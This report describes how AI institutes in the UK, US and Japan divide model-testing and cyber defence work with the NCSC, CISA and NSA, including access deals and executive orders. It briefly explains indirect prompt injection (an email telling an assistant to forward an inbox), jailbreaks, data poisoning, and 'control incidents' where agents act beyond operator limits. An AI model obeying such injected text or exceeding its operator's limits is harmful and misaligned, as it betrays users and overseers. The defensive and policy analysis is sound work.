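# How AI Institutes Work with National Cyber Security Agencies

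## What AI institutes and cyber security agencies do

Since 2023, several governments have set up AI institutes, public bodies that study and test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day). These governments already had cyber security agencies, which defend computer networks and advise others on how to protect theirs. The two kinds of body developed separately, with different staff and secrecy practices. Their work now overlaps because AI models can find and exploit vulnerabilities (flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker can use), and because AI systems are also software that attackers may target.

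### The AI institutes

The United Kingdom and the United States each created an AI safety institute during the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) to mark a focus on dangers such as cyber attacks and weapons.

On October 12, 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described itself on its website as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and what it calls priority access to top models. It evaluates the risks that AI poses to national security and public safety and researches ways to reduce them. AISI is not a regulator and cannot order a company to submit a model or forbid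 a release, so its access depends on developers' cooperation.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which he called "pro-innovation, pro-science" in a statement on the department's *AI Safety Institute* page. By October 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

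That last change almost certainly follows from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the order takes its definition of SI from the existing legal definition of AI, and that older documents keep their wording unless an agency revises them. NIST posted a notice that it was updating its terms, and it edited its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. The name CAISSI appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance dated October 16. NIST still uses CAISI for earlier items in the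 centre's news list.

In American government documents from this period, "SI" means any AI system, not only one that outperforms every human. Readers will see both terms, which Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found side by side on State and Energy department web pages.

In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the same description of the renamed centre, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those related to cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models,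 including whether those from adversary countries contain backdoors (hidden ways in), and argues abroad against foreign rules that the US government considers burdensome.

None of those tasks comes with the power to compel cooperation. Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily agreed to pre-deployment testing, in which CAISI examines their models before release. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive called the arrangement a significant reversal for an administration that had earlier scrapped AI security reviews as too burdensome. It reported that the White House was also considering mandatory reviews.

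Japan followed in February 2024 with the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries had agreed on principles for advanced AI. Its secretariat sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) says it supports public and private efforts by examining evaluation methods, bringing together Japanese companies and researchers, and working with foreign institutes towards a common approach. Much of its output is guides, for instance on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. J-AISI has kept "Safety" in its name, and like its British and American counterparts it has no power to license or ban a model. All three belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,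 which the United Kingdom coordinates.

### The cyber security agencies

Cyber security agencies have a longer history and, in two of the four cases below, close ties to espionage.

| Agency | Parent body | What it defends | Whom it advises | Secret intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), UK | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | The country's networks, above all government and critical infrastructure | Departments, infrastructure operators, businesses, the public | Yes, as part of GCHQ |
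| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), US | Department of Homeland Security | Civilian federal networks | Federal agencies, infrastructure operators, state and local governments, the public | Receives classified reports but is not a spy agency |
| National Security Agency (NSA), US | Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War | Military and other national security systems | The armed forces, defence contractors, and the wider public through joint guidance | Yes, it collects foreign signals intelligence |
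| IPA, Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Japanese companies and public bodies, mainly through advice | The same companies and public bodies | No |

Signals intelligence is the interception of communications and other electronic signals. An agency that intercepts a hostile state's traffic may learn which vulnerability that state is using before any victim notices. The NCSC opened in 2016 to share such knowledge with people outside the intelligence community. As the National Technical Authority for cyber security, it is the government's official source of technical advice on the subject, and it publishes much of that advice.

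The United States divides the same functions between CISA and the NSA. CISA, a civilian agency that Congress created in 2018, can order civilian federal agencies to fix a vulnerability, but a private hospital or power company is generally free to ignore its recommendations. The NSA dates from 1952 and combines codebreaking with protecting the government's most sensitive systems. It also has an AI unit, which the NSA (2026) now calls its Super Intelligence Security Center. In October 2026 that unit wrote guidance with CISA and CAISSI, so secret and civilian work are not completely separate.

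Ties to an intelligence agency also have a drawback. A spy agency that discovers a software vulnerability can report it to the software's maker or keep it secret and use it against a target. GCHQ and the NSA both take part in formal reviews that decide whether to disclose a vulnerability. Companies that share details of an unreleased model with such an agency have reason to ask whether it will use the information for defence or for spying.

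### Three problems under one name

People use "AI security" for different problems, and the British institute's name adds to the confusion. In AISI's name, "security" refers mostly to dangers that AI creates for everyone else, whereas an NCSC specialist who speaks of the security of AI usually means protecting the AI system itself. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, clarified some of this by asking what role the AI plays in an incident. The AI can be the target. An attacker can also use it to deceive people, by writing a more convincing fraudulent email, or a defender can use it to deceive the attacker, as part of a honeypot (a decoy system that lures intruders).

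**Protecting AI systems from attack.** CISA gathered more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for an exercise on this problem. SecurityWeek reported that the participants rehearsed incidents that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of the systems and information connected with it. Indirect prompt injection is an example of such an attack. If an AI assistant reads its user's email, an attacker can send a message with a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox. The assistant may comply, because a language model does not fundamentally distinguish the text it should process from the instructions it should follow. Kate, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, told the British computing society BCS in an interview that this weakness is hard to remove because it lies in how such models work. Designers can limit the damage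 by filtering inputs and giving each part of a system only the privileges it needs.

**Protecting everyone from attacks carried out with AI.** In these attacks, the AI may be working as its maker built it to, and the victim may not use AI. For example, after a software company publishes a fix, a criminal can have a model compare the old and new versions of the program, identify the flaw, and write code to attack hospitals that have not yet installed the fix. Kate said that the time between when a vulnerability is disclosed and when it is exploited was shrinking before AI and will very probably shrink further. She had weaker evidence that attacks are becoming more sophisticated. In some recent attacks on software suppliers, the intruders seem to have let AI write their code, and defenders stopped them quickly because the intruders lacked expertise of their own.

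**Using AI for defence.** AI models that can help criminals find flaws in software can also help its owner find and repair them before release. Kate expected that some responses would need to be automated where attacks move faster than people can react, but warned that attackers could exploit the automation itself. Human approval is not a real safeguard if the person doesn't understand the proposed action. She was more worried about a divide between organisations that can adopt AI for their defence and those that cannot.

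The categories overlap. An attacker who hijacks a company's AI assistant and uses it to break into the company's other systems has both attacked an AI system and used one in an attack. Other incidents have no attacker. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, may go beyond its instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for cases where an agent breaks the limits its operator set by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

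### How testers measure a model

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, rather than what it will do for an ordinary user. To measure hacking ability, testers typically set a task whose result a computer can check. For example, they might plant a flaw in a program and hide a string of characters that the model can read only by exploiting the flaw. They give the model the tools a human specialist would have, such as a command line, and limit its time, steps or cost. Since a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, they repeat the task and report how often it recovers the string.

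A cyber range simulates a break-in at a company more realistically than a single puzzle of this kind can. It is a simulated computer network, sealed off from real systems, with its own machines, user accounts and weaknesses. The model has to find a way in, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a target. Testers can record how far it gets even when it fails, and if it deletes a database on the way, no real system is affected.

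Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that block them, such as training the model to decline or filtering what users ask and what the model answers. Testers often switch them off for a capability evaluation, because a refusal could look like an inability. A model can therefore score high on hacking ability and still be of little use to an amateur criminal, whom the safeguards may stop. A determined attacker may find a way around them, and anyone who can download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can try to train its refusals away. Specialists test the safeguards separately by trying to trick the model into helping. Other studies measure "uplift", or how much better people perform with the model's help. CAISSI has invited public comment until February 22, 2027 on a draft about how to conduct such studies.

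All of these methods share a weakness, which Kate described to Powell. A test environment always differs from real operations, and nobody can test every capability of an AI system the way engineers test traditional software. She concluded that designers should build systems so that a failure stays contained, whatever the tests found.

### What each side lacks

An institute can make its tests more realistic only if it knows what real attacks and systems look like. Cybersecurity Dive quoted Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber policy official, as saying of CAISI that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them." A threat model describes who might attack, how and why. The agencies that investigate real intrusions and read hostile states' communications have the best information for building one. They also know details that an institute needs to build a realistic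 range, such as which old machines a water company still runs and how quickly its staff install fixes.

Institutes also lack a ready audience among the people who run networks. A hospital's IT manager has little use for a model's score on a cyber range, but may well act on an NCSC or CISA warning to install fixes faster, because IT managers already use such warnings in their work.

Some of the American institute's gaps are in resources. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* judged that the government lacked the capacity to deal with extreme risks from frontier AI, and proposed an enlarged centre with high-security computing facilities. In 2025 CIO Dive reported concerns about proposed cuts to NIST's budget and the departure of key staff. CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, but officials from across the government can test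 models in classified settings through an interagency task force at the centre.

Cyber security agencies have threat intelligence and the public's attention, but the institutes have the relationships with AI developers, early access to models, and staff who know how to draw out a model's full ability. Kate said that AISI is largely responsible for AI safety testing in the British government, and that the NCSC works with it on models with hacking ability and on the strength of their safeguards. Without an institute as a partner, an agency would often not learn what a new model can do until its release, when attackers can start trying it too.

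## How the United Kingdom divides the work between AISI and the NCSC

The British government keeps AISI and the NCSC as separate bodies and relies on them to cooperate. Kate, the NCSC technical director, told Powell that AI safety testing "largely sits with" AISI, and that the NCSC helps test models that can hack and the strength of safeguards.

Safeguards concern both AISI and the NCSC because of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. AISI deals with jailbreaks because they give criminals access to dangerous capabilities, and the NCSC does because they are weaknesses in software products.

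In practice AISI also studies attacks on AI systems. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), lists several such projects from that year. In a study with the developer Anthropic, AISI examined data poisoning, in which an attacker adds corrupted examples to a model's training data to create a hidden weakness. An exercise with the company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. The division between AISI and the NCSC is therefore closer to one between research and advice than one between dangers from AI and dangers to AI. AISI finds out what models can do and how they fail, and the NCSC tells organisations how to protect themselves.

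### Why security advice stays with the NCSC

The NCSC's advisory role is based on its title of National Technical Authority for cyber security. A hospital that wants to secure a new chatbot therefore has one official source of advice and doesn't have to choose between the views of two government bodies. The NCSC is not a regulator, and it cannot fine the hospital for ignoring its advice.

This division of work could have become less clear in February 2025, when AISI added "Security" to its name. The UK government's press release on the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, addressed this in passing by calling the NCSC the national technical authority for cyber security, "including AI". The NCSC had already been working on AI security for a long time. Kate mentioned its *Principles for the Security of Machine Learning*, which she described as some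 of the first guidance of its kind in the world, and its support for a European standard for baseline security requirements for AI systems.

Ministers describe AISI's job more narrowly. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in answer to a written question that AISI builds an evidence base about AI's risks to inform government decisions, and that regulation of most AI systems, by a wide margin, should take place where organisations use them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On that view, for example, the bank regulator deals with a bank's AI, and AISI supplies knowledge about the underlying models.

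### What the 2025 renaming changed

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. AISI would focus on weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but not on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would do research with the Home Office, and AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess frontier AI.

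Kyle said in the same announcement that AISI's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If both were right, the renaming mostly made AISI's existing work clearer to the public and other departments, and brought it closer to the ministries responsible for crime and defence.

Ten days after the Munich speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that he had also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Testing open models matters for cyber defence because attackers can download them on the day they are released and run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor their use. AISI can also download and test these models without anyone's permission, but it may not get access before attackers do.

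The letter and the press release both say that AISI works with the national security community, "including building on the expertise of" the NCSC. This wording indicates that the two should cooperate, but it doesn't specify what each should send the other, or when.

### Which links have evidence behind them

The most concrete formal link is the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced at a NATO cyber defence conference on November 25, 2024. According to its launch notice (LASR, 2024), its funding was £8.2 million from the Integrated Security Fund, a government budget for national security projects. Security World Market's *UK aims to stay one step ahead* describes this as the first round of funding under a "catalytic" model, in which public money is meant to attract investment and collaboration from industry. LASR would also seek partners abroad, starting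 with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Plexal, the innovation company that helps run LASR, listed both the NCSC and AISI (under its old name) among the partners. The others were GCHQ, Dstl, the foreign and technology ministries, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* lists the NCSC, GCHQ and AISI's parent department at the time, but not AISI itself. The NCSC's membership is therefore more certain than AISI's, which may be little more than nominal.

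Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security* describes LASR's mission as reducing risks "to and from AI", which covers the interests of both bodies. LASR also aims to build British skills in the field. Oxford's part of the research covers weaknesses in AI supply chains (the data, software and suppliers that go into an AI product) and how ready countries are to secure AI. This is longer-term work than testing a model just before its release. LASR gives people from the two bodies a reason to meet, but these descriptions do not identify it as the channel for urgent test results.

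The evidence for that channel is mainly officials' statements. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the NCSC and defence science agencies "work closely with AISI" to follow developments and address cyber threats, and that AISI's findings reach national security partners. Kate also called the relationship close. Narayan was slightly more specific in July 2026, when he told the Business and Trade Committee that AISI shares what it learns with the security agencies and the NCSC so that they can reduce the risks to critical infrastructure (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

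All three accounts come from inside the government. None explains how the sharing works or mentions secondments, shared staff or a written agreement between the two bodies. Such arrangements could easily exist without publicity, since the NCSC is part of an intelligence agency.

Joint activities are better documented. Beaumont wrote that AISI ran several exercises and briefings in 2025 with national security partners and other parts of government, to help them plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. AISI and the NCSC have also published joint blog posts. In October 2026 both put their names to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It announced that they were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which is better evidence of a working relationship than a general statement that they work "closely".

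### Access to models by agreement

AISI can warn the NCSC about an unreleased model only if the developer lets AISI test it, and no British law requires the developer to do so. According to a statement from the Commons science committee on Wired-GOV, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to AISI. But Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee found AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing. The committee wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused.

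Access later improved. By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to Beaumont. The government had also signed memoranda of understanding (written statements of intent) with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which included commitments to work with AISI. Narayan told the MPs in July 2026 that AISI had evaluated all the core recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He said the United Kingdom was the only country outside the United States that could examine these companies' closed models before release, and that to his knowledge no country outside the United States had obtained such access by law. He said companies cooperate because AISI has the staff and skill to tell them something useful.

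Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, said that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that a short testing window had left it with only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models. He pointed to AISI's results in the safety documents that developers publish with their models, and offered the committee more detail. Both claims can be true, because AISI can test every important model and still have too little time to test some of them well. Narayan also called Britain's access "very tenuous" and agreed that Britain could not stop a release.

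AISI's access to American companies' new models proved tenuous in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold them back from British testers. The White House said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

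On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. Still, a request from Washington had been enough to interrupt access that AISI had spent almost three years building. The interruption presumably also affected the NCSC, because AISI is its main source within the British government on what new models can do.

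### The frontier AI bill

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* used media reports to describe an earlier government plan for an AI bill. The bill would have made developers' existing voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

Ministers have since become less keen on the idea. At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that this overstated English law.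 A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Even if Narayan were right, a limit on training models in Britain would not help AISI examine a model trained in California.

Narayan sounded more willing to legislate in his October 12 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, in which he promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). The government said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from AI-related risks. It would also look at how organisations should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Those changes could give the government better information about what goes wrong after deployment, but as announced, they would not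 entitle AISI to see a model before release.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which questioned Narayan in July under its previous name, wants more than this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the committee published on November 18, found that the United Kingdom still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps, including no statutory powers to obtain models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a public body and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. At present, the developer decides what to do if it disagrees with AISI's conclusion that a model's safeguards are too weak.

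Narayan urges caution because he thinks the present method works. He did not rule out a statute, but told the MPs that any change should be judged by whether Britain keeps the access it has. The September episode weakens that argument, because AISI's skill did not protect it from a decision by the US government. But a British statute might not have protected it either. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese firms beyond British jurisdiction, and a company facing conflicting demands from the British government and its own would probably obey its own. A frontier AI bill would therefore help more in a dispute between AISI and a developer than in one between the British and US governments.

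### The case for two bodies, and against

The best argument for keeping AISI outside GCHQ is that it can work openly. It has published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing, and a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science* with more than 76,000 participants. Governments, companies and academics use its free testing software, including Inspect. Outside scientists can check and correct this work. The NCSC also publishes a good deal, but it is part of GCHQ, which has to keep its sources and methods secret. A research group there would probably need clearance to publish much of what AISI now releases routinely.

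Separation from GCHQ may also make developers more willing to share unreleased models, because they have less reason to worry about showing them to a scientific body than to a spy agency. Beaumont, however, attributed their cooperation to evaluations that are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk", and Narayan gave a similar explanation. Neither said that the separation played a part.

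Some critics think AISI is already too close to the security services. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took AISI's partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. AI Now, a research group, argued that such use carries serious risks because of the models' security weaknesses. An institute that helps the armed forces adopt AI could also find it harder to say that a model isn't safe enough for them. The renaming documents describe Dstl's role as assessing risks and capabilities, not helping the armed forces adopt AI, but the concern would be stronger if AISI were part of GCHQ.

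Dividing the work between two bodies also requires handovers, which take time. Suppose AISI finds, a week before a model's release, that the model can reliably break into a common type of office network. Someone at AISI has to recognise that the result matters to defenders and pass it on without breaching the developer's confidence. NCSC staff then have to work out which organisations are exposed and draft advice that doesn't reveal an unreleased product. In a single organisation, the tester and the adviser could work together from the first day. When the testing window is already short, a delay of a few days could mean that defenders are warned only after the model is released.

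In July 2026, Andy Burnham's government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026), although AISI's website still named the old department in October. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that the prime minister had "scattered" responsibility for technology policy across government. The October announcement on AI defences named four bodies, including the culture department. But the move may make coordination easier for AISI, because it now belongs to the department at the centre of government. Jade Leung, previously AISI's chief technology officer and now its vice-chair, is another link to the centre, because she will also advise the prime minister's AI Taskforce on security (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of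 the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The old plan for a bill would have given AISI arm's-length status, whereas the move brings it closer to the centre.

Outsiders have few ways to judge how well the handovers go. Narayan described the sharing with the NCSC as internal, and MPs have had trouble even arranging to meet AISI. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in a September 2026 letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for an answer, and then received a date when its members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Parliament oversees GCHQ through a different body, the Intelligence and Security Committee, which takes most of its evidence in private. Both committees could therefore miss a warning that was lost between AISI and the NCSC.

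Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers repeat it. But that doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret. The government could say who decides which test results go to the NCSC, how quickly they must arrive and how often they are sent, without describing any attack or merging the two bodies.

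## How the United States divides the work among NIST, the NSA and CISA

Britain has one main body that tests models and another that advises on defence, while the United States divides this work among the institute at NIST, the NSA and CISA. In 2024 the institute led the government's testing of AI for national security risks and chaired a taskforce that included the NSA and CISA. An executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to need special handling, and left NIST with only a consulting role in that decision. Since then, White House officials have also become more involved in running the institute.

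### The TRAINS taskforce

The US AI Safety Institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members besides the institute as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce covered nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional military risks, as well as cyber security.

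The NSA and CISA could supply the threat intelligence and knowledge of real networks that the institute lacks, and a national laboratory may be able to build realistic copies of industrial equipment for tests. NIST said members would jointly develop evaluation methods and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), assess risks and run red-teaming exercises.

Little is public about how much of this has happened. In a note added to its announcement in May 2026, NIST said that TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. It also said that month that evaluators from across government took part in the institute's tests and regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. NIST did not name any benchmark, assessment or exercise that TRAINS had completed in either statement. The results may well be classified, given the subject. The public evidence indicates that the taskforce advises the institute,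 but does not show whether it has produced tests of its own.

### The institute's agreements with developers

A few months earlier, in August 2024, the institute had signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes as the first of their kind. They provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release. Access before release gives the government time to prepare, and access afterwards lets testers examine the version that people use, which may have different safeguards.

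On May 5, 2026, the institute, by then called CAISI, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older partnerships to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI therefore had agreements with five leading American developers.

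NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where NSA staff, for example, could use methods they cannot show to the developer.

The administration had become more interested in testing because of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach after Anthropic called the model too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software vulnerabilities. Companies had their own reasons to cooperate. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that they needed governments' expertise to do tests related to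 national security.

The developer decides what to do after a test, since NIST wrote only of "voluntary product improvements". Outsiders also don't know what counts as a dangerous result. Devin Lynch, the former White House cyber official, said CAISI would need to publish what it was testing for, "not just who it's testing with".

The Commerce Department took the announcement of the three new agreements off its website within a week, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The old link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website. Removing the announcement makes the agreements harder for the public to follow, though it doesn't cancel them.

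In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). By November the institute had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. However, in October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with the institute (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The institute also signed joint guidance with the NSA and CISA. But it no longer tells the public how capable particular American models are, which is the information a network defender would most want from it.

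### What the June 2026 order says

President Trump signed the executive order on June 2, 2026, after postponing it for about two weeks because companies worried about overregulation. An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days with a new model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, but the final text gave it 30. The final text also specified that the Commerce Secretary would act through NIST's director, which the first draft did not.

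Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a multi-step process for frontier models, with different officials responsible for each step.

**Designing the test.** The order gave three officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The officials are the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through CISA's director. They must consult the National Cyber Director (the White House official who coordinates cyber policy), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary acting through NIST's director. Consultation normally means the three officials must ask for NIST's views but may reject them. Washington Technology overstated NIST's role by listing it among the bodies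 that would establish the process.

**Setting the threshold.** The process must also determine how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". If the benchmark were 100 simulated break-ins, for instance, the threshold might be success in 60. The real tasks and threshold are secret.

The order then assigns this determination to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other War Department representatives as appropriate. NIST is not on this list, although it runs the institute that has tested more frontier models than any other civilian body in the government.

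The order's phrase "such a determination" could mean the choice of a threshold or the judgement that a particular model has passed it. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, treats the NSA's director as the person who designates models, as does Washington Technology. This is the more natural reading, since a separate clause lets developers ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. On either reading, the NSA has the final say on the most important decision.

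**Giving early access.** A developer may give the government a covered frontier model "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Public release comes after that, although news reports often described the period as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on September 1, the government could have it from August 2. The order doesn't specify how much later the public release would be, or which agency would hold the model during the 30 days. Access is subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cyber security, intellectual property and use.

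**Choosing partners.** Developers and the government would select the trusted partners together. This is meant to let important organisations strengthen their systems before attackers can obtain a comparable model. Another section of the order directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

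| Step | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST |
| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, others in the War Department as appropriate |
| Provide up to 30 days of early access | The developer, if it agrees | No one specified |
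| Select trusted partners | The developer and the federal government | No one specified |

The section ends with the proviso that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company that skips the process breaks no rule in the order, but Levi and colleagues warned that it could have more difficulty winning government contracts, getting early access to federal security resources or becoming a trusted partner itself.

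CISA has a substantial role. It helps design the benchmark, has a say in the designation, and has separate instructions to protect civilian networks. The Treasury leads a separate clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. NIST has a much smaller role than its leadership of TRAINS would suggest. But the order leaves the taskforce and the institute's agreements in place, so there are now two arrangements for testing the same models.

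### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order also called for a voluntary framework that would tell developers how to take part. On August 3, 2026, an official told reporters that the administration had finished it on time (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests assess whether a model can carry out cyber attacks, and that talks on the next steps were under way. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

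Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to pass or fail them. But the order does not classify the framework, only the benchmarking process, and a White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) quotes the official as adding that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

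Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, had asked four government bodies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7, and it sued them on September 1. It requested the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted, and the criteria for granting access to models, but not the classified tasks or thresholds. Without the requested information, it argued, Congress cannot oversee the programme, and a company that fails to become a trusted partner cannot find out why.

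The government had shown the framework to some AI companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that this preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right called for the framework's publication. A large company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a small one may not learn that the rules apply to it until an official calls.

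In September the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy about the documents, but it then declined to produce the key ones. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published in early November, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director sent the refusal in a letter. The framework was still unpublished then, three months after its completion.

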